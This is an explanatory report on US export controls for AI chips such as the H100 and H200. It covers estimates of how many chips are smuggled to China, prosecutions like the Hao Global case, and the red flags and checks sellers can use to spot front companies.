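# Detecting the diversion of AI chips with methods from sanctions and export enforcement

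## What do the chip export controls cover, and what counts as diversion?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors made for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B300, and buyers usually get them inside servers that hold several. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the more powerful chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches.

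Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, a use or a place that its export authorisation does not allow. Court records and investigations describe AI chips being diverted to China through front companies, third countries and faked inspections. Sanctions officials, bank investigators and customs officers have long dealt with hidden buyers and false papers in other trades, and some of their methods may work for chips. How well they work depends on what the export rules prohibit, which has changed several times, most recently in November 2026.

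### What a licence requirement attaches to

The simplest control applies to an item. BIS lists sensitive goods by code, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an item needs a licence usually also depends on its destination. An H100 can go to a Japanese company in Japan without a licence but needs one for China. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in it, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way. In November 2026 BIS also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there.

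Other controls apply to named parties. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies and people to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. For years BIS applied it only to the exact names and addresses listed (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). A September 2025 rule extended it to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS suspended that rule within two months.

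An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. A chip that needs no licence for an office computer may need one for a missile programme or for certain Chinese supercomputers.

Since November 2023 an exporter has also needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that exporters later asked BIS whether this requirement still applied, and that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did. An unlicensed shipment to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore be unlawful even if the chips never enter China.

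These controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country. For example, a Malaysian data centre may need a US licence to sell its servers to another company in Malaysia, even if no American takes part. The controls also cover many goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Without this extension, they would not cover most AI chips, which are made in Taiwan.

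### What a seller has to know

Many of these controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which under the US rules includes being aware that a fact is highly probable as well as being sure of it. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts they already have or deliberately avoids finding out. Red flags are published warning signs that oblige a seller or bank to ask further questions before going ahead. Under this definition of knowledge, a seller who sees a red flag and asks nothing will struggle to claim ignorance later.

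Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer named Central South CAD Center, which BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this and was aware of circumstances that should have led it to look further. Cadence pleaded guilty in the criminal case, admitted conduct that included 61 violations of the export rules, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier.

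Whether a seller has violated an end-use control depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. A seller who asked sensible questions and got convincing lies has not violated the control, even if the server is in Shenzhen a month later. Controls on an item and its destination are stricter. Shipping an H100 to China without a licence is a violation whatever the shipper believed, although a criminal conviction requires wilful conduct.

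Financial sanctions, run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), apply to people and their property, while BIS controls apply to goods and follow them from owner to owner. An American bank must freeze the assets of anyone on OFAC's main blocking list and may not do any business with them, but a company on the Entity List can still hold and use a dollar account. Banks screen every payment against OFAC's names because a payment from a sanctioned person is itself an offence. In chip diversion, the offence is the shipment, and the payment may look like any other purchase of computer equipment.

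### How the rules measure a chip

The legal measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The multiplication makes scores comparable across number formats. On 16-bit numbers the H100 performs only about 989 trillion operations per second, but 989 × 16 is 15,824, almost the same result. The legal measure excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which rely on skipping zeros in the data. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that BIS converts 790 million TPP into roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which agrees with the H100 figure.

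The main threshold in entry 3A090 for data-centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their area. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

### How the line moved

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the power but had a slower connection. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for connection speed, so the controls covered those versions too. The same rule introduced the headquarters requirement. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed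 it again three months later, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It softened this requirement by sorting countries into three tiers. Close partners could expect approval, China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal, and each country in between got a quota, the 790 million TPP mentioned above. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026.

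Meanwhile, the US had loosened its policy towards China itself. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. On the same day, the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, a case about smuggling Nvidia chips to China (The Wire China, 2026).

### What may lawfully go to China now

A BIS rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) sets the export terms for the H200. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. It previously applied a "presumption of denial" to these chips, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal, and still does for more powerful chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory, and is under both limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at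 about 36,000.

An applicant has to satisfy a long list of conditions:

- American customers must not face delays because of the sale, and shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from the shipments there.
- The Chinese recipient must check its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over the internet.
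- The applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Because of the testing condition, the chips go from a factory in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China.

The opening is also limited to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if the same H200 is shipped from Singapore, if one Chinese company transfers it to another, or if a Chinese company wants it for a data centre abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of ten companies with US approval to buy, may therefore install a licensed H200 in Beijing but should expect a refusal if it asks to install one in Malaysia.

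In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that exports of licensed chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was reluctant to allow imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when Beijing started granting import licences in August, it required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

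The same news report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), estimates that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Dividing the $2.4 billion in revenue by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales in that quarter or the count is too high. US law treats chips in Hong Kong as already in China.

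Diversion is harder to identify with the H200 than with the B300. A B300 in a Chinese data centre is almost certainly there unlawfully, but an H200 may be there under a licence. An investigator cannot tell from the chip alone, and needs to check that the serial number, the licence and the name of the approved recipient all match.

### Who knows the next holder

A chip changes hands many times on its way to a data centre. A designer such as Nvidia orders chips from a foundry, the factory that etches them, and a packaging company mounts them. A server maker then builds them into machines. A distributor often handles the sale, and a freight forwarder arranges transport. The table shows a typical chain, though large customers often skip some steps.

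| Handover | Who knows the next holder | Who usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packager to designer | Both know the designer that placed the order | Neither can be sure whom a little-known designer is working for |
| Designer to server maker | The designer knows the server maker | The designer may have only a name for the final customer, or none |
| Server maker to distributor | The server maker knows the distributor | The server maker relies on the distributor's account of the buyer |
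| Distributor to buyer | The distributor deals with the buyer directly | The designer and server maker have no direct contact |
| Freight forwarder to delivery address | The forwarder knows the address and the name on the papers | The forwarder rarely knows who will use the machines |
| Data centre to its customers | The operator knows who holds each account | Everyone earlier in the chain |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regulated the first handover closely. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the designer has a recognised status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. Very few foundries can make such chips, which makes the duty practical to enforce. Distributors are far more numerous, and BIS has sometimes excluded them. Perkins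 Coie note that neither BIS's special authorisation for vetted data centres nor the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed sales through a distributor. An exporter who sells directly at least knows the name of the recipient. Ordinary licence-free sales carried no such restriction, so a designer may lose track of its product after one or two steps.

### Smuggled, resold and rented chips

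Public debate often treats all Chinese access to restricted chips as smuggling. Three different things are going on, and they leave different traces.

When hardware is smuggled, the buyer named on the order is a front, or the papers give a false destination for the servers. Because this deception exists at the time of sale, a careful seller, bank or customs officer can find signs of it, such as a company with no history or an address that could not house a data centre.

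Hardware can be diverted through resale even if the original order was truthful. A real data centre buys servers, installs them, perhaps passes an inspection, and later sells them to someone who could not have bought them directly. The offence is the reexport or in-country transfer, and the first seller may have done nothing wrong. No check at the time of sale could have caught it, so detection depends on checking again months or years later.

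A Chinese company can rent computing time over the internet from a data centre in another country, while the chips stay where the export papers place them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power this way was not an export. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Under the rule of November 2026, supplying a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s' worth, now generally requires a licence. BIS also suggested in that rule that some earlier arrangements had already been unlawful, a view that Morrison Foerster call contestable.

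A count of all the Nvidia computing power that Chinese companies use therefore includes licensed H200s and rentals that broke no rules when they began, as well as diverted chips.

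## How many AI chips are diverted to China, and how is the number estimated?

The two main public estimates come from American research organisations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), which estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power and AI progress, published *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, and a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

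Both figures are estimates that start from a few dozen news reports and court cases and add assumptions about undetected smuggling. They cover only hardware that physically entered China, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist considered two routes. In the first, many sellers in China each obtain a modest number of chips through shell companies abroad. They estimated the total for this route by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips and made direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese websites. Because the true number might be half or double that, they used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They assumed that each seller sold 17 to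 1,000 chips a month.

Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000

That is not far from the published median, which comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, works out the total, and repeats this many times to produce a full spread of results. The median is the middle result, and a 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

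The sales figure per seller is the weakest part of the estimate. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. If all 75 sellers sold that many, the total would be 15,000. Grunewald and Fist assumed a higher average because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may never talk to a journalist. This is reasonable, but it means most of the estimated 140,000 chips come from large deals, only a handful of which are known.

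In the second route, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips in a year and sends 40 to 99 per cent on to China. The paper gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers used only the first route in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that they used both, and a 5 per cent chance that its whole approach was wrong.

The paper also makes a rough check using a search that found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the others. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips. The paper puts little weight on this figure because the stock numbers came from one forum, some of the listings are probably fake, and the biggest deals would not be advertised there.

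### Epoch's two calculations

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China twice, once from chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from chips received in China.

The calculation from outside China has four steps:

1. List the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
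2. Discount the doubtful cases. The largest is the prosecution of people connected to the server maker Supermicro, and Epoch assumes that between half and all of those servers reached China. For Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, it assumes anything from none of the missing chips to all of them.
3. Apply a general discount for false or exaggerated reports. The median assumption is that 80 per cent of what remains is accurate.
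4. Divide by the share of all smuggling that has come to light, with a median of about 25 per cent.

With the middle value of each range, the 282,000 falls to about 191,000 after the second step and 153,000 after the third. Dividing by 25 per cent then gives about 610,000. Epoch's simulation, which draws from the full ranges, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

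The detection rate in the last step accounts for most of that interval's width. The 153,000 becomes 1.5 million if one case in ten comes to light, and 190,000 if eight in ten do. Epoch gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 per cent in its text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch expects a higher rate for chips than for other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals their earlier deals. The comparison with tax is limited because tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion they normally miss, and nobody has published anything similar for chips.

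Epoch's calculation from inside China multiplies the number of sellers by the sales of each, as CNAS did. Epoch kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when journalists reported less about the market. It also raised its upper limit for sales from April to July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20 and at least one very large seller was active. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from sellers, so Epoch assumed that sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade and scaled the result up. This gives a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

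Epoch then averaged the simulated results from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either calculation's interval, because averaging rarely pairs a very low draw from one with a very low draw from the other. But the calculations are not independent, since five cases appear in both and both use evidence from the same few newspaper investigations. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

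### Why 140,000 and 660,000 are not rival answers

Epoch's estimate is nearly five times the CNAS estimate, but most of the gap comes from what each one measures. The CNAS estimate is a count of chips over one year, while Epoch's is a measure of computing power over two years.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. By the legal measure of chip power, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, and an A100, the generation before the H100, equals about a third of one. A smuggler who sends 1,000 B200s instead of 1,000 A100s therefore moves about seven times the computing power. The mix of smuggled chips shifted toward newer ones between 2024 and 2025, as Blackwell chips, including the B200, became available.

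Epoch converted the earlier estimates to make them comparable. The 2025 figures in the middle column come from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate by a year.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
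| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

For 2024, Epoch's chip count is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. This agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for sellers and sales. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged a typical seller's sales, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

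The remaining uncertainty matters for policy. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end of the interval, about a third at the median, and more than half at the high end.

### Sales and purchases inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there can advertise and public institutions can publish what they buy. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes the largest documented sales. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. It relied on sales contracts,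 company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui were selling B200s, H100s and H200s. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

The Financial Times documented at least $1 billion in chips diverted to China over three months, about $400 million of it through one seller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips. At that pace, 96,000 chips would arrive in a year, about a third of Epoch's estimate for 2025. This figure is a minimum, so it does not refute Epoch's estimate, but the newspaper did not document most of the trade that Epoch estimates.

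Universities and military units publish tenders and contracts, which provide another kind of record. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, is based on a review of 26 procurement and corporate records. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school from a little-known Chinese supplier, for 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 a chip. In January, its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

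A week later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips. According to Political Wire's summary, *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), two of them, both known for military ties, had bought chips in the previous few months.

These purchases are strong evidence that restricted chips reach buyers whom the United States has specifically barred, but much weaker evidence of how the chips got there. The supplier of the two H200s may have bought smuggled chips or resold licensed ones, although the new licences do not cover a university on the Entity List. It is also unclear how the old A100s and A800s arrived, since Chinese companies could lawfully import them before the controls of 2022 and 2023.

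The quantities in these records are also tiny. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in university and institute contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS noted that the chips were often part of large orders for many products, and that the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A search for Nvidia's name in contract titles would miss purchases like these.

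Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to trace 374 companies involved in the trade. It concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop military buyers. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times found about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware in a set of 3,800 such records. The records ran from 2019 to 2025, so some predate the controls, and a tender shows only that a unit wanted the chips.

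Procurement records are a poor basis for estimating the total, because private AI companies, which probably buy far more chips than universities do, do not have to publish their contracts. The records are more useful as leads, since each names a buyer and usually a supplier, from whom an investigator can trace the chips back.

### What prosecutions can and cannot show

A criminal case can establish who bought the chips, what they told the seller and where the servers went, which a market survey cannot. But its figures cover only the people investigators caught, and are allegations until there is a plea or verdict. Epoch's list includes 1,776 H100s from a case involving a company called Hao Global. That entry is based on a plea deal, according to which the chips are believed to have reached China.

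The two largest entries, Supermicro and Megaspeed, are still allegations, and together they make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 per cent. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that three people conspired to divert $2.5 billion of servers. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, notes that the indictment did not name the company, and Supermicro has answered earlier reports of smuggling by saying that it follows all US export rules. FDD and Epoch both cite the indictment for the value of the servers shipped in April and May 2025, but FDD gives $150 million and Epoch gives $510 million. In the Megaspeed case, the evidence is that Nvidia catalogued 50,000 fewer chips at the company's sites than the company had imported, though the missing chips are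 not necessarily in China.

Epoch AI treats the total from known cases as neither a minimum nor a maximum, because some of the allegations may prove false and some smuggling has certainly gone unnoticed.

The number of cases is also a bad guide to the trend in smuggling. The known total on Epoch's list roughly doubled when prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026, although the alleged shipments took place in 2024 and 2025. A rise in prosecutions may mean that smuggling has grown, or that BIS has hired more agents. Schemes that involved an American company, bank or warehouse are also more likely to reach American courts than ones run entirely between Malaysia and Shenzhen.

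Better records would help to separate these explanations. Epoch could not tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in China were among those prosecutors later described in the Supermicro case. With serial numbers for both sets, investigators could compare them. A large overlap would suggest that the known schemes supply most of the market, while a small overlap would suggest that most smuggling remains hidden.

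### Nvidia's changing account

For a long time Nvidia disputed that chips were being diverted. On 17 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Fortune reported that he argued the newest systems are hard to smuggle because they weigh nearly two tons. But weight is little obstacle to a company that ships by ordinary freight under false papers, and most restricted chips on the Chinese market were in much smaller servers or on single cards. Nvidia has also dismissed smuggling claims as "tall tales", according to FDD. When the Financial Times published its findings two months after Huang's remarks, Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or financial sense, because it supports only authorised products.

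In December 2026, Huang said that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) reported this on 2 December, and Dent (2026), in *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*, wrote that he had made the admission to legislators in Washington. A day later, ANI's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) reported him as saying that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting any.

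A permitted buyer can divert chips after the sale, so the first part of what ANI described as an apparent contradiction need not be contradictory. His defence of Megaspeed is a separate claim about one customer, and US officials have been examining that company's ownership and missing chips.

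## How do front companies get past a list of names, and can ownership checks stop them?

An exporter checking a new customer usually starts with the Consolidated Screening List, a US government search tool that combines the Entity List with lists of restricted parties from the Treasury and the State Department. Screening software compares the customer's name with every name on the list and allows for different spellings. If nothing matches, the sale goes ahead unless something else about it looks wrong.

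A front company poses as the real buyer while buying for someone else. It easily passes a check against a list of names because it has its own name and the list contains only parties that officials already know about.

### Why the search finds nothing

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted only the names on the Entity List, it followed what it called the "legally distinct" standard. According to its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country, even if they traded under another name, but not subsidiaries with their own legal identity. If BIS had listed a company in China, that company's sales office in Malaysia was also outside the restrictions, unless BIS listed the office separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

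A listed company could therefore set up a new firm abroad and have it place the orders. BIS said it had often published new rules to add such firms to the list, and that their owners could simply create more. To add a firm, a committee drawn from several government departments must have specific facts about it and approve the addition by majority vote. Until then, a search of the list for the firm's name finds nothing.

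Selling to a front for a listed company can still be an offence, since the listed company is the real recipient. But a search of the list for the front's name doesn't show the seller that connection.

Buyers of AI chips often need a licence even if they are not on any list, because the requirement depends mainly on the destination and on where the buyer has its headquarters. Even a Chinese company with no military ties therefore needs a front to buy chips without a licence. The front has to hide where the chips are going, and the easiest way is to say that they are staying in the United States, because a domestic sale needs no licence.

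### Janford Realtor

In November 2025 federal agents arrested four people over exports by Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford. In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the Department of Justice alleges that the company never took part in a property transaction and existed to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

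The indictment describes four exports. In the first two, the group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors say the group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, lied about the destination and never applied for a licence.

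All four defendants are charged with conspiring to break export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. None had responded to Fortune's enquiries when *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reported the arrests. On 1 December 2026, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the claims about Janford as allegations.

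If the allegations are true, a careful seller could have noticed several things:

- The customer's name was that of an estate agency, but it was ordering processors for data centres.
- It had no property business that could explain the name, and no obvious use for the chips.
- Its address was in an office building at a Tampa road junction. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* calls this a "phony address".
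- Ten H100 supercomputers need far more power and cooling than an ordinary office has.

But one of the alleged conspirators was a seller. Brian Raymond, the third defendant, ran an Alabama electronics company that supplied chips to Ho. According to Gerut, the indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. If he knew where the chips were going, as prosecutors allege, no check he ran on his customers would have stopped the shipments. Only a company further up the supply chain could have done so, by asking the distributor who its customers were. The group also allegedly bought from other vendors and placed orders through a second American company, so any one seller may have seen only part of the total.

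### Hao Global

The Houston case, Operation Gatekeeper, involved more money and has produced convictions. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

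The Wire China used court papers to reconstruct the purchases. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips through Hao Global, which the article describes as a shell company. The vendor was Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware to other companies as part of its data-centre business.

In the first deal, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight H100 chips, so the order included as many as 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but it was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

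The second order, worth $55.6 million, was for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The real customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February.

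After that, the chips went to warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that workers there covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that does not exist. They say Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business in New York, instructed the workers in a group chat. The exporters then allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

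In May 2025 agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips, and the group apparently thought thieves had taken them. According to the criminal complaint, someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised a team to check the goods first. The team opened boxes marked SANDKYAN and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia labels, while agents watched on camera.

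Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial in March 2026. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Even so, some of the facts were open to a seller who looked beyond the paperwork:

- A shell company with no apparent data centre was ordering about $160 million of chips.
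- The named end user changed from an American company to a Thai one between the two orders.
- The boards needed someone to build servers around them, so the seller could have asked who would do it and where.
- A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. The 300 boards in the second order would therefore have needed about 3 megawatts, and the Thai company could have been asked to show that it had this.
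- The seller could have contacted each named end user itself, using details that did not come from Hsu.

The last check is probably the most useful, because it does not depend on the customer's honesty. If Hsu used the Thai company's name without its knowledge, the company could have told Lenovo that it had ordered nothing. If the company was part of the scheme, a phone call would not have been enough, and someone would have had to visit the site.

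Hsu's bank could see that a $1.5 million deposit arrived two days before he paid out the same sum, but Lenovo probably could not.

### The warning signs BIS published in 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives eleven red flags for sales of advanced chips. BIS issued it on 13 May 2025, after Hao Global's orders and the two exports that Janford allegedly completed. Exporters already had a more general list of red flags. Several of the new ones apply to domestic as well as foreign customers, which matters because both front companies were American.

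The table groups the eleven and suggests how a seller could check each one without relying on the customer's word.

| Red flag | Independent check |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received far more afterwards | The seller's own records, though not those of other sellers |
| A home address for more chips than one person could use | Maps and street photographs |
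| Little or no presence online, or an English website that differs from the original | Web searches and archived pages |
| An unknown installation address, or a headquarters or parent company that the customer will not disclose | Company registers, where they are open |
| A recipient whose business does not need many chips | Business licence and company filings |
| An address shared with a listed party, or similar to one | Address search of the screening lists |
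| An end user whose address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company | Maps, or a visit |
| A purchaser in a country that needs a licence | The order itself |
| A data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space | A visit or an independent audit |
| A cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China | The cloud company's customer records, which a seller rarely sees |

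BIS also advises sellers to find out when a customer was incorporated, who owns it and what it does. It recommends asking the customer for a signed statement of the end use and the data centre for written confirmation that it can run the servers. It advises extra attention to data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At 10 kilowatts per server, 10 megawatts can power up to 1,000 servers, or 8,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling.

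Signed statements are a weak defence against someone like Hsu, who gave Lenovo false assurances. They make it harder for a liar to claim a misunderstanding later, and BIS says a customer's refusal to sign may be a red flag. But a seller learns more from facts the customer does not control, such as what is actually at the address.

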